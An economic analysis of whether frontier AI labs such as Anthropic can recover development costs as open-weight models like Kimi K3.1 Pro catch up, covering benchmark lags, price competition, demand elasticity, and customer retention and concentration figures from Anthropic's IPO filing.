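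Real use is closer to what businesses pay for than any exam. Agent Arena ranks models on more than 17,500 long sessions in which people gave them actual work. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its second place on Artificial Analysis's index suggests that exams miss something users notice. K3.1 Pro did improve a lot on K3, especially in running commands reliably, where its score rose from −4.5% to +7.9%. Cloutier and colleagues consider K3 and GLM-5.3 good enough for many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's growth, unlike R1, which they say nobody used for valuable work.

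### Keeping up on a tenth of the compute

Such short lags are surprising, because Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With training costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a tenfold difference equals more than two and a half years of growth. If ability depended only on compute, GLM-5.2 should have been about that far behind. CAISI put it six months behind, which corresponds to a difference in spending of only about 1.5 times. That leaves a factor of about six due to other causes, though the comparison is crude, partly because Anthropic used some of its compute to serve customers.

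Distillation probably explains part of how quickly open-weight models catch up, and another part comes from knowing what works. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because a lab will put far more effort into a method once somebody has shown that it works. Public information can be enough to rebuild a breakthrough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

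Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French lab Mistral, and they talk to friends at other companies. Frontier labs learn from their competitors too. They read DeepSeek's papers and can hire its staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

A shortage of compute can lead to more efficient algorithms. A lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, and DeepSeek has developed several efficient methods. But Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster overall. Most of the big advances came from Google and OpenAI, and some of those advances save more compute on larger models.

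Better chips and more efficient models also make older abilities widely available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier models of at most a year earlier. A user with such a card can run these models without an API. Chinese labs benefit less from new chips because of American export controls, though some smuggle chips or rent them through cloud companies.

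Epoch AI roughly estimates that a lab that learned how a new model works on the day it appeared might still need about three months to train its own. Post-training is quicker, which may be why K3.1 Pro arrived so soon after Fable 5.1. If the next advance depends on a much larger pre-training run, followers will probably need longer. American labs are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and they can use their strongest models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese models may already be widening.

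### How much revenue the lag exposes

Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. CAISI's tests suggest that open-weight models trail by six months or more, in which case they match only the older models that bring in the rest. An open-weight model that trails by 64 days, as K3.1 Pro does, also matches some of the newer models that bring in most of the revenue.

The illustrative lab, whose price halves when a rival matches its model, falls about $0.5 billion short of recovering its development cost with a 64-day lead. With a 95-day lead, based on Kimi K3's lag, it comes out about $0.2 billion ahead. Whether copying keeps this lab from recovering its cost therefore depends on which tests resemble its customers' work. In July, a customer who wanted web pages built could have switched to K3 with little loss, but one who needed long, unsupervised jobs done had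 much more reason to stay.

As Nicolas pointed out, though, frontier labs keep releasing newer models. By 3 December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. A customer who found that K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 could move to the cheaper model or pay for Fable 5.2. The lag determines how long Anthropic can charge a frontier price for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2's value to that customer depends on how much better it is than K3.1 Pro.

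Slower progress would hurt a frontier lab even if imitators stayed the same number of months behind. At the early-2026 speed of 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag leaves closed models 8 points ahead. At half that speed, the same lag would leave them only 4 points ahead, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for the newest model.

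## What happens to prices when a close substitute appears?

How much extra a customer will pay for a better model depends on the price of the next-best one and how much the customer values the difference in quality. Economic theory gives a clear answer in two simple cases, and the AI market partly follows it. Older abilities become very cheap very quickly, while the newest models have mostly kept their prices.

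### Identical products and better ones

Suppose two companies sell the same model, and serving a million tokens costs each of them $1. If one charges $1.50, the other can charge $1.49 and take every customer. The undercutting continues until the price reaches $1, where a further cut would lose money on every sale. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Development spending doesn't affect the final price, because a company has already spent that money whether or not it wins the next sale. The result assumes that customers compare prices and can switch freely, and that each company has enough computers to serve everyone.

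Companies that host the same open-weight model come close to these conditions because they all run the same weights. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek's V3 and only two sellers of OpenAI's GPT-5. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that hosts often charge very different prices for the same model and that faster hosts charge more. Both studies use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface.

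The seller of a better product can charge the price of the worse one plus whatever the difference is worth to the customer. In an illustrative example, a completed task is worth $200 to a customer and a failed one costs $50. A closed model succeeds 80% of the time, so using it is worth an average of 0.80 × $200 − 0.20 × $50 = $150 per task. An open-weight model costs $5 a task. The customer will choose the closed model only if it leaves them at least as well off as the open-weight model would.

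| Open model's success rate | Average value of using it | Left after paying $5 | Most the closed model can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $112.50 | $107.50 | $42.50 |
| 78% | $145.00 | $140.00 | $10.00 |

In general, if V is the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and s each model's success rate,

ceiling = price of the open model + (s_closed − s_open) × (V + L)

Each percentage point of the closed model's lead in success rate is worth $2.50 a task here. If the closed model costs $12 a task to serve, its lab earns up to $30.50 a task when the open model succeeds 65% of the time and loses at least $2 when it succeeds 78% of the time. The closed model still succeeds more often in the second case, but it needs a lead of at least 2.8 points to cover its serving cost.

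The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. At $2.50 a point, Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro would be worth $12.50 for repairing existing software and $40 for rewriting whole programs. The ceiling also depends on the cost of failure. If a failure cost $500 instead of $50, customers would lose money on average by using the 65% model, even if it were free, and the closed model could charge up to $60, its full value to the customer. Against the 78% model, it could still charge $19.

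The formula gives the highest price a lab can charge if its only competitor is the open model. Two frontier labs with equally good models would undercut each other towards the $12 serving cost, however far behind the open model was. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly equally good, so each may limit the other's price more than any open-weight model does.

### Yesterday's ability gets cheap

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. For each of six benchmarks, it took the score of a well-known model and looked for later models that scored at least as well for less. Prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

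| Date | Cheaper model that matched GPT-4's science score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 itself | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Phi 4, from Microsoft, is the only open-weight model in this list, and it lowered the price by one cent. Closed models from OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google accounted for the rest of the drop. A lab's old model can lose its value even without competition from open-weight models, because the lab and its closed rivals keep releasing small models that do the same work.

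Later estimates are lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year and gives reasons to doubt the earlier figures, which ignored reasoning models and relied on benchmarks that small distilled models are unusually good at. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range. Nicolas's tenfold fall is at the top of that range.

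Epoch AI's newer estimate measures the cost of finishing a task instead of the price of a token. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the total cost. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, so a lab can raise its price per token and still make the customer's work cheaper.

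Whether a lab can withstand falling prices depends on how fast its serving costs fall. Better chips explain only part of the fall in prices. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which leaves other causes to explain a further fall of about 3.4 to 6.7 times a year. These include better software and smaller models, which reduce costs, and thinner profit margins, which reduce only the price.

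*The Price of Progress* tries to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep prices close to cost. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong post, found that open-weight prices fell more slowly and more evenly than prices in general. The post suggests that cheap open-weight models may have forced down the prices of closed models released after them. If so, part of the overall fall came from closed labs accepting lower margins, and prices have at times fallen faster than costs, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument requires.

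### The newest models hold their price

Labs rarely cut the price of a closed model after launch. In weekly data weighted by use, Demirer and colleagues found price changes in 0.9% of cases for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models. New closed models often launched at their predecessor's price. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, launched at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Customers responded by switching to better models. The average price that OpenRouter's users paid barely changed in 2025, at around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis's index. A lab that keeps releasing better models can therefore earn about as much per token as before, even while the price of any given level of ability falls sharply.

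Cheaper models fall in price over time, but flagship prices have not always fallen. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years, equivalent to annual falls of 47% and 36%. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz tracked three years of list prices and found that flagship models had become cheaper and then more expensive again by May 2026.

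Labs cut some prices that summer. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model, on 30 June at an introductory $2 per million input tokens and planned to charge $3 from September. On 10 August it made the lower price permanent, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The article also describes falling prices for all the big labs' cheaper models and steadier prices for their flagships. Kimi K3 came out between the launch of Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's decision to keep the lower price, but OpenAI was also cutting its API prices aggressively, so open-weight models were probably not the only reason for that decision.

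By the autumn, Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, according to Sacra's profile. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. By that estimate, sales would have grown by about 52% without the cuts, instead of 47%.

Anthropic's gross margin held up after the price cuts. Nicolas puts the direct cost of its sales at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026 and $4.8 billion for the first nine months, so the third quarter also cost about $2.4 billion. That was 14% of revenue, a slightly smaller share than before. Like the first-half figure, it excludes the cloud partners' share. If each token sold for less and serving costs didn't take a larger share of revenue, the cost of serving a token must have fallen at least as fast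 as its price. One quarter can't settle whether that will continue, but it is better evidence than list prices, which ignore discounts. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us* (2026) also warns that headline rates often differ from what customers pay.

### How buyers respond to a cheaper model

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if below one. Estimates for language models range from almost zero to slightly above one.

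The lowest estimate of price sensitivity comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens. Models that were 10% cheaper were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, and the study concludes that closed labs keep their pricing power for important work. But better models usually cost more and attract more customers, so comparing across models makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

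Demirer and colleagues saw the same problem in their data. Their first estimate of elasticity, which compared different models on the same day, was 0.55. They then compared hosts selling the same open-weight model, which kept quality nearly equal, and adjusted for lasting differences between hosts. This gave an elasticity of 1.11 from 32,539 daily observations. OpenRouter automatically sends many requests to cheap hosts, so its software accounts for some of this response. Switching hosts is also much easier than deciding to use more AI, and Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be considerably smaller in the short run. Only open-weight models vary in price between hosts, so the study has no equivalent estimate for Claude or GPT.

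Nagle and Yue instead asked how much customers could save by switching. They collected daily data on prices and use from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models supplied about 80% of tokens and earned 96% of revenue. The average price of closed models in the summer, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models, which scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a science test.

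For each closed model in each week, Nagle and Yue looked for a cheaper open-weight model that scored higher on the same benchmark. Where they found one, they calculated the bill as if every customer had switched. Switching would have saved 57% to 80% of all spending on the platform, depending on the benchmark and the rule for choosing a replacement, with a median of 71%. Across an estimated worldwide market of $35.1 billion, that would be $24.8 billion for 2025. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

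The $24.8 billion is an upper estimate of wasted money because the calculation assumes that benchmark scores fully measure quality. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on the public ones that Nagle and Yue used, so some GPT-4.1 customers were probably paying for ability that the benchmarks didn't measure. Others may have preferred a familiar supplier or wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. Nagle and Yue say they cannot tell these reasons apart. Extrapolating from OpenRouter to the whole market is also risky, since OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the market and its users are unusually willing to try new models.

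Demirer and colleagues found similar discounts of 87% to 90% for open-weight models with the same score. They also showed that the value of a better model varies by use. Programmers used models with an average score of 0.51 on Artificial Analysis's index, while translators used models averaging 0.32. Input tokens cost an average of $1.40 per million for search-engine marketing and $0.17 for translation. In the terms of the worked example, a few points of extra reliability are worth a lot in some trades and almost nothing in others. A later version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2026), again reports a 90% discount and finds that the price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold.

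Another study from 2026, *AI Premium*, uses OpenRouter data to explain share prices. Shares that tended to rise when AI use grew went on to earn higher returns, but only when the growth was in closed models and among paying or experienced users. The pattern did not hold for growth in open-weight use. The study measures what investors reward, and investors could be wrong about where the profits will go.

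### Can open models cap prices without winning customers?

Nick Patience, an industry analyst, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price" (Patience 2026, *Edition 15* of an AI newsletter). The worked example supports this. With no rival, the lab could charge up to $150 a task for its closed model. When the 65% open-weight model is available, the lab can charge at most $42.50, even if no customer uses the open-weight model. Low market share is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models don't harm the labs.

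Open-weight models have been gaining share. They supplied about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Estimates of their peak share that summer range from 30% to 45%, but by December it was back to about a quarter. Nicolas reports that their share of paid tokens then rose from 32% in January 2026 to 70% in October. Closed models still accounted for 72% of spending.

| Paid use on OpenRouter, 2026 | January | October |
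|---|---|---|
| Closed models' average price per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open-weight models' average price | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Ratio | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Difference | $0.93 | $0.44 |
| Closed models' share of tokens | 68% | 30% |
| Closed models' share of spending | 90% | 72% |

Although Nicolas takes the rising ratio as evidence that the labs' premium is growing, the premium in dollars fell by more than half, and labs pay for development in dollars. Closed models' share of spending also fell, with the January share calculated from the prices and token shares. Some of the fall in their average price came from customers choosing cheaper closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than from cheaper flagships.

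These figures are consistent with open-weight models setting a loose ceiling on closed-model prices. In October, customers were paying six times as much for closed models as for open-weight ones, so the open-weight price alone did not set the closed-model price. The ceiling is also higher near the frontier, because large open-weight models cost more to run. Tunguz found in July that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper.

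Nagle and Yue's data suggest that the labs' own small models are close substitutes for open-weight ones. If open-weight models had disappeared, switching to equally good closed models would have raised their users' spending by an amount equal to only 1.0% to 3.5% of the platform's revenue, because products such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite were almost as cheap. That calculation assumes that closed models' prices would have stayed the same, so it doesn't show how far Google and the others would have raised them without open-weight competition.

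One reply to Patience is that computing capacity is scarce. Undercutting works only if the cheaper seller can serve the customers it attracts, and a host whose chips are all busy has no reason to cut its price. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter also suggests a shortage.

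Scarce compute does not necessarily help a frontier lab, though, because the lab has to buy compute too. In the worked example, suppose the cost of compute doubles and the open-weight model's host passes on the increase. The open-weight price rises from $5 to $10, which raises the closed model's ceiling from $42.50 to $47.50. But the closed model's serving cost rises from $12 to $24, so the lab's margin shrinks from $30.50 to $23.50. Most of the gain goes to the owners of the chips. A lab benefits only if it booked capacity earlier at a lower price, or if hosts are so short of chips that they charge well above their own costs.

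Capacity is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips suit that work especially well. Anthropic's sales would grow at about the same rate if they kept growing 47% a quarter, as they did in the third quarter, and the number of tokens sold would grow even faster as prices fell. If demand slowed while new data centres kept opening, the shortage would ease and hosts would have room to compete.

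Another reply is that cheaper tokens lead people to use more of them. To maintain its gross profit after a price cut, a lab needs use to grow by more than it would take to maintain revenue, because the extra tokens cost money to serve. The table shows how much growth that would take if the cost of serving a token stayed the same. It uses the two margins that Nicolas reports for Anthropic, 85% before cloud partners' fees and the cost of free users, and about 65% after them. The last column shows how much use would grow after each cut at the 1.11 elasticity.

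| Price cut | Extra use needed at an 85% margin | Extra use needed at a 65% margin | Extra use at an elasticity of 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
| 30% | 55% | 86% | 49% |
| 50% | 143% | 333% | 116% |

Even the highest estimate is too low for extra use to make up for a lower price, so a lab that cuts its price only to match a rival probably loses money on the cut in the short run. If Anthropic's $600 million estimate leaves out the extra use that lower prices brought in, the true loss was smaller.

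Over a longer period, use of OpenRouter grew roughly eightfold. It handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, or over 30 trillion a month, according to a16z's *State of AI*. By the summer of 2026 it handled about 250 trillion a month, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%, but its total revenue grew 29% a month. It is unclear how much of that growth came from lower prices, because models also improved and some customers had previously bought directly from the labs.

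Closed models' share of tokens on OpenRouter and their price both fell between January and October, so paid volume there had to grow about 5.3-fold for their sellers to earn the same amount. Total volume, including free use, grew eightfold over a slightly different period. Sellers of closed models therefore probably earned more on OpenRouter in October than in January, although most of the new use went to open-weight models.

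## Which customers stay, and what do they keep paying for?

Growing use helps a lab recover its costs only if the customers who use more keep buying from that lab. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models by the token to developers, as agents that write software, as seats for office staff and as subscriptions for individuals. OpenAI also runs a free service with advertising. Customers can leave some of these products much more easily than others. Anthropic's two filings are the best evidence on who pays. The evidence on OpenAI's customers is mostly indirect because the company has not yet published a prospectus. Parekh (2026), writing about Anthropic's filing in the newsletter post *AI*, expects one next year.

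### How retention can reach 900%

Net revenue retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what it spent a year earlier, with customers who have left counted as spending nothing. Rijo reports that Anthropic put its figure at about 900% on 30 September 2026. In June, before the filing was public, PitchBook (2026) had estimated between 140% and 170%.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a figure can arise. A lab has 100 customers who each spent $10,000 last year trying out a model. Over the next year, 60 leave, 30 double their spending, and 10 build the model into their main products and spend $840,000 each.

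| Customers | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that leave | $600,000 | $0 |
| 30 that double their spending | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 10 that build on the model | $100,000 | $8,400,000 |
| All 100 | $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 |

The group spends nine times as much as it did last year, so its net revenue retention is 900%, even though most of the customers have left. Gross revenue retention counts each customer's spending only up to last year's level, and here it is 40%. If all 100 customers had stayed and spent $90,000 each, net retention would still be 900%, but gross retention would be 100%.

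The 10 customers who expanded can outweigh 60 departures because every customer started out spending so little. The following year the group starts from $9 million, so it would have to spend $81 million to reach 900% again, and losing one large customer would cut revenue by 9%. Anthropic's retention rate will therefore almost certainly fall a long way, even if its customers stay as loyal as they are now.

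Anthropic also started small, with revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about a twelfth of what it earned a year later. If the 900% compares those two quarters, customers who were already paying a year earlier supplied about $12.4 billion, or 73% of the latest quarter's revenue, and new customers supplied the rest. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, also attributes the figure to customers who started small and expanded.

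More than 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Parekh. This growth is good evidence that many customers found far more uses for Claude once they had tried it, but weak evidence that they will stay. At least 92% of these customers have therefore been spending at that level for less than a year, and few have yet had to decide whether to spend that much again.

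### A few large buyers who can leave at short notice

These large customers spent $26.1 billion in the 12 months to September, 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Some 1,900 of the large customers spent more than $1 million each, and about 250 of those spent more than $10 million. Even if every other large customer had spent $1 million, the top 1,900 would still have accounted for $16 billion, or about 46% of revenue.

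The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Sacra adds that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five's share must have fallen from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending grew by only about 6% between the second and third quarters, while everyone else's grew by more than 60%.

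That estimate is rough, because the 25% is rounded and the five companies may not be the same in each period, but it suggests that Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter came largely from its biggest buyers. This is mostly good news for an investor worried about concentration, which Azhar does not consider a major issue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters, reports that two customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%.

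Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice, Kahn found in the prospectus. Usage-based billing brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, and a customer billed this way who stays but halves its usage pays half as much. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

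At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of services it had yet to deliver, up from $10.8 billion in June. That is equal to about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales, down from 85 days in June at the second quarter's rate. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year commitments, but up to September its sales were growing faster than the value of these undelivered contracts.

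Buyers have reason to avoid long contracts while models change so fast. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space," said Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. But they may feel little pressure to look for a cheaper model. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half the companies in the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter. Even a free replacement would save them no more than that, and they would have to test it first.

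Companies that resell AI inside their own products are in a different position, because tokens are one of their main costs. According to 量子位, some investors guessed that the two 12% customers of 2025 were Cursor, which makes a code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but nobody has confirmed this. Both products let users choose between Claude, GPT and Gemini, so a lab's share of a reseller's business can change even if the reseller doesn't cancel anything.

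Anthropic also sells through another kind of middleman, the cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Parekh, these sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A business can easily start buying Claude there through an account it already has, but it can also easily switch to a competing model sold in the same marketplace.

Anthropic may also drive away some paying customers by enforcing its rules more strictly. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking those rules. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation. At list prices, the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February and June would have cost at most about $34 million, or 2% of the lower estimate. Either rivals are copying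 Claude on a far larger scale than Anthropic has publicly alleged, or most of the money comes from other kinds of rule-breaking. Stricter enforcement would cost Anthropic sales in either case.

### Paying by the token

The table shows what the main products cost and what a customer would still owe after it stopped using them. The Anthropic prices come from Sacra.

| Product | Price | Still owed if use stops |
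|---|---|---|
| Claude API | $2 to $10 per million input tokens, $10 to $50 per million output tokens | Nothing, unless the customer agreed to a minimum |
| Claude Enterprise | From $20 a seat per month, plus use at API prices | Seat fees until the term ends |
| Claude Team | $20 to $25 a seat per month, or $100 to $125 for heavier use | Seat fees until the term ends |
| Claude Pro and Max | $20, $100 or $200 a month | Nothing after the current billing period |
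| ChatGPT free tier | Nothing, because advertisers pay | Nothing |

Developers who buy through the API lose the least by stopping. A customer can keep using the API for years and still pay less each year, because better models need fewer tokens for the same job. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who moved to the new model would have to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

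API customers can also become competitors. In 2025 Cursor said its most expensive subscription relied on multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and other model suppliers, according to 量子位. It has since released its own coding model, Composer 2.5, built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor can use data on what its users ask for to adapt an open-weight model, and it has a strong reason to do so because it pays for every token they use. Few of the Fortune 500 customers have such data or as strong a reason to build their own model.

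### Coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read a company's code, change it and test the result, often for hours at a time. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue by February 2026, according to Morningstar, equivalent to about an eighth of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. The figure excludes revenue from programmers who use Claude through Cursor and similar tools.

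Programmers keep finding more work for these agents. Lorica argues that companies write more software when it becomes cheaper to write, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. A lab selling to programmers can therefore cut the cost of each task and still see customers' total spending rise. Lorica also warns that early customers often differ from later ones, and that programmers have adopted AI with unusual enthusiasm.

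Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Claude had 54% of the coding market, up from 42% six months earlier, and that OpenAI had 21%. Creative Strategies' *Anthropic and the Intelligence Utility Thesis* treats this as the clearest sign that programmers' enthusiasm is turning into lasting business for Anthropic.

The estimate would be doubtful evidence of loyalty even if Menlo had no stake in the result. A supplier that gained 12 points in six months took most of them from other suppliers and could lose them just as fast. Sacra describes companies that pay both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is best. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost work this way in the third quarter, when users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz also mentions problems over data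 retention with Fable and a possible summer lull.

OpenAI's business sales doubled in the same quarter, which fits that account. It is unknown how much of the increase came from Codex, or how much came from programmers who had left Claude Code. OpenAI's total includes both companies that switched from Claude Code to Codex and companies that added Codex but kept Claude Code, without separating them.

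### Seats for office staff

Fixed fees per seat bring in steadier income, but the amounts are small. Rijo reports that employers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If each cost $75 a month, Deloitte would pay about $420 million a year, or 0.6% of four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Many of those employees probably use far less than $75 worth a month.

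Office work could become more like coding. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with documents and other software, as a preview in January 2026. It told investors that Cowork's adoption had outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage. But people adopt new tools partly out of curiosity, and $75 a month suggests that most office staff still use Claude for short jobs.

There is little independent data on business customers. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards and expense software, can see which AI suppliers its clients pay. In April 2026 its data showed Anthropic with more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios. Ramp records payments, so its data does not depend on managers' memories or investors' hopes. But a customer count treats a company with five seats the same as Deloitte, and Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI without any company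 leaving OpenAI.

### Individuals and advertisers

Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers spent about $9.2 billion in 12 months, an average of $230 each, which is slightly less than a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month. The average includes small businesses that spent up to $100,000, so the typical individual must have paid for much less than a full year. Some had joined partway through the year and others had cancelled, and the totals don't separate the two groups. Individuals who pay monthly can cancel at any time, so only satisfaction or habit keeps them, and either can last for years or end quickly if a rival offers something better.

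OpenAI has by far the largest consumer audience, with more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. It shows advertisements to people on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. It expected $1 billion a year from advertising, or roughly $1 per weekly user. One subscriber paying $20 a month therefore brings in about as much as advertising to 240 weekly users. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was over $40 billion, so advertising would supply at most 2.5% of it.

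One advantage of free use for a lab worried about open-weight models is that nobody can undercut it on price. A competitor would have to offer a better product or be better able to fund a free one. Google is the obvious candidate, since its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August and it has its own chips to run the app on.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plans by Anthropic to sell advertising, and the company promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep Claude ad-free. Its paying customers therefore cover the cost of its free users. A free user is valuable to Anthropic only as a future subscriber or as an employee who asks for Claude at work.

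### Leaving for another lab or for an open-weight model

Spellbook built its contract-review software for lawyers on Claude. After Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which does similar work, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a November 2026 Forbes report cited by Sacra. Spellbook moved because its supplier had become its competitor, and price and quality had little to do with the decision. Anthropic will face the same problem in every profession it enters, including those where its customers already sell software.

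Spellbook's money still went to a frontier lab, but some of Cursor's no longer does. This affects whether the labs can recover their costs. If a customer moves $100 of spending from Anthropic to OpenAI at the same price, Anthropic loses $100 but the labs' combined revenue doesn't change. If the customer moves the same work to open-weight models at October's average prices on OpenRouter, the hosts collect about $16 and the frontier labs collect nothing. The $16 is a rough estimate because the averages cover different mixes of work.

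A customer who switches labs does not always keep spending the full $100, since labs often win customers by charging less. After OpenAI's price cuts in the summer, its cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in the week to 18 August, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, though OpenRouter cautions that tokens are a poor measure of spending. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% and OpenAI's about 49%, so their combined revenue grew by almost half even if some customers moved between them.

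Anthropic's profit would fall noticeably if enough of its customers' spending moved to open-weight models. Its five biggest customers spent about $3.6 billion in the third quarter. If they had moved half of that elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost $1.8 billion of revenue and saved around $0.25 billion in serving costs, and its adjusted operating profit would have dropped from $2.5 billion to about $1 billion. Part of any money that went to OpenAI would have reduced OpenAI's loss, while money spent on open-weight models would not have helped pay for a frontier model.

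Customers threatened to switch to cheaper models in mid-2026. Axios reported that companies were shocked by their AI bills, and Altman called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Matt Rogers, who runs the food-waste company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open-weight models were as good.

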